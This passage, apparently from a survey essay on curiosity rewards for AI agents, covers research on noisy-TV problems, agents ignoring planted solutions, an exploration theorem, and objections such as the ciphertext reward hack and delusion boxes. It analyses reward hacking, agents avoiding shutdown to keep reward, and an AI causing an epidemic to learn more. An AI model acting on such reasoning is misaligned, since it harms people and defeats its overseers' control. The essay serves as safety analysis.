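For the coin that is either fair or double-headed with equal probability, the first flip has an information gain of 0.31 bits. The expected r_dl is 0.36 bits, and the expected r_sum is 0.07 bits if one more flip follows and 0.31 bits if ten follow. So r_sum becomes accurate in a long episode, while the error in r_dl disappears only as the agent runs out of things to learn.

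Elmoznino and colleagues tested the rewards in three environments of this favourable kind:

- In the first, the agent chose where to measure an unknown function, and some regions gave noisier measurements than others. Agents using r_sum or r_dl did as well as one rewarded directly for the final test score. The agent rewarded for surprisal sought the noisy regions and did worse than random choice.
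- In Mastermind, a code-breaking game, all three rewards worked well without noise. The researchers then picked one colour per game and replaced it with random colours before scoring each guess. The surprisal agent fell below random play, while the other two still did well.
- In Alchemy, the agent had to discover how potions transform stones. Making the results random for one type of stone again put the surprisal agent below random choice.

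These experiments strongly support progress rewards in noisy settings, because the same agents did well or badly depending on whether noise was present. But the frozen models were trained specifically for each environment, unlike general language models, which Elmoznino and colleagues describe as often poorly calibrated. The frozen models had also learned from random actions, so their predictions may get worse as the agent explores less randomly.

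### Agents that ignore what they find

Some researchers use "curiosity" for a behaviour instead of a reward. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) defines environmental curiosity as recognising and investigating unexpected but relevant observations. None of the agents in the study received a curiosity reward. The researchers planted complete solutions in three sets of tasks, usually in a file whose name identified it as the solution, and recorded whether the agents found and used them. Both columns give shares of all runs.

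| Tasks | Found the solution | Used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | Over 90% | At most 6% |

An agent counted as using a solution if any of its commands referred to that solution, even just to read the file. In AppWorld, documentation offering the complete solution appeared in 98 per cent of one model's runs, and the model requested the solution in 0.5 per cent of runs.

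Some agents found a solution but didn't use it, and inattention fits the evidence better than suspicion of a trap. Engländer and colleagues had another language model classify the agents' written reasoning in these runs. It found no case of an agent rejecting a solution out of suspicion, and in most cases the reasoning never mentioned the solution, although written reasoning may omit a model's reasons. Agents did use solutions that the researchers put directly into their instructions.

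The size of the gap depended on the set-up. On Terminal-Bench, giving one model more computation for reasoning raised the share of runs in which it used solutions from 11 to 37 per cent. On SWE-Bench, adding a file-editing tool improved task scores but made agents less likely to use a solution they had found. Three attempts to train the missing behaviour failed.

Engländer and colleagues conclude that even well-configured agents ignore the solutions they find in most trials. That conclusion is too strong for Terminal-Bench, where one fine-tuned model found the solution in 79.7 per cent of runs and used it in 50.3 per cent, or about 63 per cent of the runs in which it found the solution. The models date from 2025, so the strongest models of 2026 may behave differently.

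### Is sampling a form of curiosity?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current language-model agents explore by chance. Schmidhuber is one of the authors. Drawing more varied answers from a model or adding documents to its prompt changes what it writes, but doesn't update its weights. They would call an agent curious only if it meets the first four of these commitments, and open-ended if it also meets the fifth:

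1. It predicts how the environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve within an episode because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions according to where it expects its predictions to improve.
4. It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context window, the text the model can read at once.
5. It decides for itself what to investigate.

An agent studying a new material might invent many hypotheses and test them in any order. A curious agent would instead predict the result of each possible experiment under competing hypotheses, run the most informative experiment, and use the result to choose the next one.

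Amayuelas and colleagues are right that Dai and colleagues' surprisal bonus fails the first commitment, because the bonus depends on the model's own text. The objection applies less well to the bonus for disagreement about the checker's reward. Amayuelas and colleagues present WorldLLM as an example of the first four commitments.

The commitments that Amayuelas and colleagues set out are a useful checklist, but they are more a new, narrower definition of curiosity than an account of how the word has been used. RND would fail the first commitment because it predicts the output of a frozen network instead of the effects of actions. The fourth isn't among the ingredients they identify in the older literature, perhaps because older agents stored what they learned in their weights and so kept it automatically. The third is looser than it sounds, since they accept prediction error as a measure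 of expected improvement, and a noisy TV can keep prediction error high when no improvement is possible.

### Three replies

One reply is that in-context learning already improves an agent's predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that it can meet the first two commitments, which weakens their argument from fixed weights. An ideal predictor of coin flips also learns, even though it is a fixed function of the flips it has seen. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that in-context learning doesn't make an agent choose informative actions, and that its gains are lost when the context is lost. Elmoznino and colleagues' agents do choose informative actions, at least where actions don't change the state. The loss of context is the stronger objection, although an agent could save its conclusions and reread them later.

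Another reply is that agents with tools already interact with their environment. Amayuelas and colleagues object that interaction doesn't by itself improve predictions, and cite Engländer and colleagues as evidence. But that study measured whether agents acted on what they found, not whether their predictions improved. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a better test, in which an agent predicts the results of some commands, observes other results, and then predicts again. Its error should fall more than that of an agent that didn't see those results.

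The remaining reply is that fine-tuning does change the weights. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that these changes come between training episodes, too late to guide the agent's next action. Their answer depends on what counts as an episode. They count WorldLLM as learning within an episode, even though it revises its hypotheses only after collecting 150 observations over several attempts. If an episode can span many attempts, a language model that is still being trained could also count as learning within one. Their objection is much stronger for a deployed model whose weights no longer change.

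None of these replies addresses the fifth commitment. People supplied the text world for WorldLLM and the datasets for *AutoDiscovery*, and SENSEI's interest score was fixed before its agent began to explore. PowerPlay was designed to invent its own problems, but Amayuelas and colleagues know of no language-model agent that meets all five commitments.

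## What an open-ended drive to learn might do

An agent that met the fifth commitment of Amayuelas and colleagues would decide for itself what to investigate, and no final state would satisfy its drive to learn. It might destroy itself, collect reward for worthless data or harm people. The arguments about these dangers are thought experiments and proofs about idealised agents, while the observed behaviour comes mostly from games and simulations.

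In 2008, Schmidhuber assumed that explaining the past better can only help an agent predict the future and solve its tasks. He acknowledged that this assumption ignored "the possibility that curiosity may actually be harmful".

An ideal decision-maker never expects to do worse by receiving information it didn't have to act to get, because it can ignore that information. But a curious agent has to act to learn, and it cannot undo every action. If it presses an unfamiliar switch that permanently cuts its own power, it can never use what it learned.

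### The exploration theorem

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. A video game that restarts after each death nearly meets this assumption. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without it.

They scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and defined the value V of a policy as a discounted average of future rewards, so a value of 1 means maximal reward forever. An agent with policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, with probability 1,

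V*(history) − V^π(history) → 0

in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. V* is the best value available from the agent's present position. An agent in an inescapable trap therefore counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the agent's real environment has a value that approaches 1 (the "No Heaven" assumption). Under these conditions, with probability 1, every possible event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event becomes inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability.

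If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They point out that mental hospitals consider even a pen something patients could use to harm themselves, so a real-world agent with no means of harming itself would have lost most of its other abilities too.

The proof works as follows:

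1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action n times and never again, although the opportunity keeps recurring.
2. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has observed, but would give it maximal reward forever after one more try.
3. The agent has to be optimal in that environment too. Since it cannot tell the two apart, it has to try again, and the same argument applies after every further try.
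4. If each try destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving k tries is at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which approaches zero.

With ε = 0.001, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 tries and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

The theorem applies to agents with a performance guarantee, not to curiosity rewards as such. Two of the known agents with this guarantee, BayesExp and Inq, do explore to gain information, but they are doomed because they must keep testing far-fetched possibilities forever. An agent rewarded for learning progress would stop pulling a lever once it had nothing more to learn from it, so the proof does not cover that agent, though the first pull could still destroy it. The theorem also doesn't specify when an agent would be destroyed,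 which could be long after anyone had stopped using it.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of AIXI that chooses between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second has an even chance of always giving 0; otherwise, it gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. If a try at step 100 fails, the probability that the second action will never give a reward is 102/103, and another try is worth at most 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the first action. The agent then stops exploring permanently. It may miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider the decision reasonable.

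### Exploring through a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot if the task is flying. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next actions. Otherwise, it picks the actions with the highest expected reward. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple simulation where some mistakes were irreversible, Mentee outperformed both its weak mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

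Mentee calculates information gain much as a curious agent would, but uses it to decide when to ask a mentor for help. The mentor chooses actions instead of vetoing the agent's proposals because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, a person may not recognise the danger in a complicated sequence of actions that an agent proposes, even if they would never carry it out themselves simply because it is unfamiliar.

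The proof assumes that the mentor's policy is among those Mentee considers possible, and the design relies on the mentor to avoid disasters. But the mentor doesn't approve the actions that Mentee takes for reward. The guarantee is therefore about Mentee's average performance and doesn't show that each action is safe.

Another approach in the survey lets an agent take only actions it can probably undo. A curious agent could then press the lamp's switch but not one that might cut its power. This is difficult because the agent needs to know which actions it can undo, and that is part of what it explores to learn.

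### Ciphertext and the key

Even an agent that never endangers itself may learn nothing of value. Schmidhuber spoke about compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI (The New Atlantis, 2009). In a talk transcribed in *AI Alignment* (2016), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts objecting from the audience. By his account, Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as a goal for advanced AI because it would lead to science and art, and Yudkowsky replied that the agent could get far more reward from a device that encrypts a simple stream of data and later reveals the key.

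Suppose the device encrypts a billion zeros with a random 256-bit key. Without the key, the result looks like noise, so the agent's compressor stores it in a billion bits. Once the device reveals the key, the compressor needs to store only the key, the length of the stream and a decryption program of, say, 10,000 bits. The code shrinks to about 10,300 bits, and the agent receives a reward of more than 999.9 million. The device then picks another key and starts again.

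No other source of data could give the agent much more reward. The agent's total reward equals the number of bits its compressor needs to encode new data when they first arrive, minus the number it needs for the same data in the end. The table compares four ways to fill a billion bits of sensor data (the figures for the street are invented for illustration).

| Data | Bits needed on arrival | Bits needed in the end | Reward |
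|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room | Almost none | Almost none | About 0 |
| White noise | 1 billion | 1 billion | 0 |
| A video of a street | 100 million | 90 million | 10 million |
| Encrypted zeros, then the key | 1 billion | About 300, once the compressor has the decryption program | Almost 1 billion |

Boredom doesn't stop the agent from repeating this. Even if the agent has learned that the next stream will also consist of encrypted zeros, it can't compress that stream until it receives the key.

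An agent can produce an encrypted stream that its own compressor can't yet decode by building a device that picks the key from physical noise and hides it. If the agent chose the key itself, the key would be part of its history, and the compressor could decode the stream from the start. With the device, the compressor lacks the key, and the controller needs only the information that the key will come. Schmidhuber's rule that the agent should store its entire history doesn't prevent this, because the agent can't store what it hasn't observed. His definition of curiosity as a desire to "create or discover" regular data whose regularity was not yet known even includes such data.

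The objection depends on the compressor's limited computing power. With unlimited time, a compressor could try all 2²⁵⁶ keys and find the short program without help, so receiving the key would bring no reward. Adding a penalty for running time doesn't solve the problem for a real compressor. If decryption takes 2⁴⁰ steps, the penalty adds only 40 bits.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask how an agent could tell in advance which data will yield progress. They prove that, under two broad assumptions about which data the world contains, the probability of another breakthrough is roughly

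2^−(t − m)

where t is how far the search for better models has got and m is the point of the last success, both measured in bits of model complexity. A gap of ten bits makes another breakthrough about a thousandth as likely as no gap would, apart from a factor that depends on the length of the data. Experiments with three simple kinds of computing system supported the trend.

An agent that followed this rule would soon give up on the ciphertext because it would see no progress. But the rule is meant for an agent that knows nothing else about its data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that knowing something about the content can justify a different expectation, and an agent that built the device knows that a key is coming. They also regard a new object as most interesting when it makes the agent's existing records easier to compress, or when those records make the object easier to compress.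 A 256-bit key that shortens a billion bits of records is an extreme example of the first case.

A designer could refuse to reward the agent for data it has produced itself, but this would also remove the reward for experiments. Physicists, for example, use particle accelerators to produce data that nobody can yet predict.

Schmidhuber's 1991 reward is less vulnerable. If the key arrives halfway through a stream and the model can use it, the expected squared error falls from 0.25 per bit to zero. The agent earns 0.25 for this drop and nothing for re-encoding the first half. When the next stream begins under a new key, the expected error returns to 0.25 and the agent loses what it gained. This protection fails if the confidence module treats each new device as a new kind of input with a high expected error.

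The objection is a thought experiment about an agent that can plan well and run any program it finds. A neural network trained to predict the next bit would be very unlikely to learn to break a modern cipher, so a curious agent today would treat ciphertext as noise. The milder problem of learnable but worthless tasks has already appeared in experiments.

The objection succeeds as an argument against making compression progress an advanced AI's only goal. Yudkowsky also used it to argue more generally that people who propose a goal tend to imagine the ways of achieving it that they would like. Schmidhuber, for example, thought of science and art, but the formula gives the highest reward for something else. Yudkowsky's 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, argues that no such simple goal is enough to produce a valuable future.

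### Agents that seek knowledge

Information gain is harder to inflate with the ciphertext, because a 256-bit key can resolve at most 256 bits of uncertainty, however long the stream it encrypts. An ideal Bayesian agent could work out the key from the first few hundred bits of ciphertext, and would then gain nothing when the device revealed the key.

In 2013, Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter described an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability and chooses the actions with the highest expected information gain. They proved that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. They also showed that it doesn't mistake noise for information and that it avoids traps it could not escape.

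The agent avoids traps because a trapped agent has little left to learn. Suppose a lever would teach it 2 bits but has a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, and it expects to learn F bits from the rest of the world. It can expect to learn 0.99 × (2 + F) bits if it pulls the lever and F bits if it doesn't, so it pulls the lever only if F is below 198. If its prior beliefs have finite entropy, as Cohen and colleagues assume for their own agent, the total information it can expect to gain is finite, and it would take greater risks as it ran out of things to learn. The calculation also includes only the agent's own losses, so the agent would treat a lever that endangered someone else as safe unless pulling it also reduced what the agent could learn.

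Mark Ring and Orseau had examined a different danger in 2011, a "delusion box" that lets an agent choose a program to replace what it observes. An ordinary reinforcement learner could use the box to show itself maximal reward forever. An agent designed to predict its observations could show itself something constant. Ring and Orseau argued that both agents would use the box, and so would an agent pursuing a goal defined by its observations, but that a knowledge-seeking agent would not.

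This follows from the ratio p(s | h, θ)/p(s | h) in the formula for information gain. If the agent has scripted the observation s, then s has probability 1 under every hypothesis θ, so the ratio is 1 and the gain is log 1 = 0. If the box only distorts real observations, it can remove information about the world but not add any.

Ring and Orseau's argument is convincing for an ideal agent that evaluates its plans by the information they would bring. But most curious agents built so far learn by trial and error from a computed reward, and a controller that could overwrite this reward would have a reason to do so. In this respect, they resemble the reinforcement learner in the thought experiment more than the knowledge-seeker. Hibbard (2014) proposes a related remedy for agents with other goals, which is to define an agent's utility in terms of its model of the world instead of its raw observations,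 so that falsifying the observations brings no benefit.

### Would a curious AI value people?

When Elon Musk launched his company xAI in 2023, he argued that a maximally curious AI would be on humanity's side, because people make the universe more interesting. In interviews, Schmidhuber has made a similar but more cautious claim. He expects curious AIs to be fascinated by life and by their origins in human civilisation, at least until they understand both.

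That qualification matters because the reward depends on how fast the agent is learning. Suppose an AI saves a million bits in its first year of studying people, and each year after that it saves half as many as the year before. It earns less than 2 million bits in total, and in the 21st year it earns about one bit. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that the usual remedies for the noisy-TV problem all make an object uninteresting once the agent has nothing new to learn about it.

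Defenders can reply that people keep producing new books, machines and ideas, which could keep an AI interested for a very long time. Nobody knows how predictable people would become to a much more capable observer. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theorem allows for continued interest, because although a long pause makes further discoveries improbable, some data keep yielding them after very long searches. However, novelty alone isn't enough. Once the AI has learned how people write songs, another song earns a reward only if it contains a pattern the AI doesn't yet know.

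People would also have to interest the AI more than any other use of its time, energy and materials. Schmidhuber writes that a curious agent gets bored with things that take more effort to compress than other things do. Musk's comparison of a universe with people to one without them leaves out the other uses an AI could make of its resources.

In MIRI's transcript, Yudkowsky argues that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable agent reasons to acquire resources, improve its own thinking and avoid being shut off, which could lead to conflict. The formula for compression progress directly supports this argument. An agent can't save more bits than it receives, so more sensors raise the limit on its reward, and more computing power helps it get closer to that limit. Shutting the agent down ends its reward. The argument is about capable planners, and nobody has observed a curiosity reward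 producing such behaviour outside simulations.

An AI can also be interested in people without caring about them, since none of the curiosity rewards includes a term for the welfare of what the agent studies. Suppose an AI learns 10 bits a day by watching a healthy town and 50 bits a day by watching the same town in an epidemic. A reward for learning favours the epidemic and gives the AI a reason to cause one if it can. The AI may not need living people for long, since an agent that keeps a full record of its observations can continue to find patterns in them after the people are gone.

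*Complexity of value*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends the more general thesis that human values don't reduce to one simple principle. It cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, and denies that the list would fit in a page of computer code. The essay concedes that this can't be settled without a theory of what makes something valuable. But the case against relying on curiosity doesn't depend on the thesis, because a formula that counts only saved bits would favour the epidemic even if some other short formula captured everything people value.

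At most, curiosity gives an AI a reason to preserve people as a source of data, and it could do that while treating them as experimental subjects. Designers could also give the AI concern for people, but that concern would have to come from another part of its motivation.

### The safety of open-ended systems

The curious agents that avoided death in video games, or played near dangerous objects, behaved as we would expect from their reward formulas. Their training gave them a reason to survive only where survival affected the reward. But the games contained nobody to harm and could always be restarted, so we can learn little from them about how a more capable agent would behave in the real world.

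Open-ended systems are a wider class that includes any program that keeps producing new tasks, designs or behaviours. In 2020, Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman argued that such systems have a safety problem of their own, because people value them for inventing things that nobody expected. Restricting the search to foreseeable results makes it safer but removes much of its purpose.

In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed calling a system open-ended, relative to an observer, if its output is both novel and learnable. The output is novel if an observer who stopped learning now would find later products harder and harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the earlier products makes later ones easier to predict. White noise isn't learnable. Neither is the encryption device's output if the device uses a fresh key for every stream, because studying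 old streams and keys doesn't help to predict the next stream. The definition therefore excludes a data source that compression progress rewards almost maximally.

The choice of observer matters for safety. A system could be open-ended to another AI but look like noise to people, who then could not judge what it was making. Requiring its products to stay learnable for people would help them supervise it, but the products could still be harmful, because people can learn to understand a new weapon.

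Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues argued in 2025 that alignment, predictability and control are harder to maintain in systems that continually generate their own behaviour. An analogy from Yudkowsky's talk helps explain why. Drawing many balls from one barrel tells you what that barrel contains, but not what is in the next. Likewise, tests of an AI's present behaviour may not apply once it has a wider range of options. An open-ended agent seeks out new options by design, so its developers would have to keep testing it as it learned.

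People can also restrict what such a system learns, as with OMNI's filter and Mentee's mentor. Herrmann and Schmidhuber argue that a truly open-ended system must learn and generate new problems entirely on its own, without people filtering the results or designing the curriculum. They also doubt that a human sense of what is interesting will suit a machine that learns differently. They may be right that human guidance limits what a system can discover, but without it, developers would need another way to stop the system from pursuing dangerous questions.
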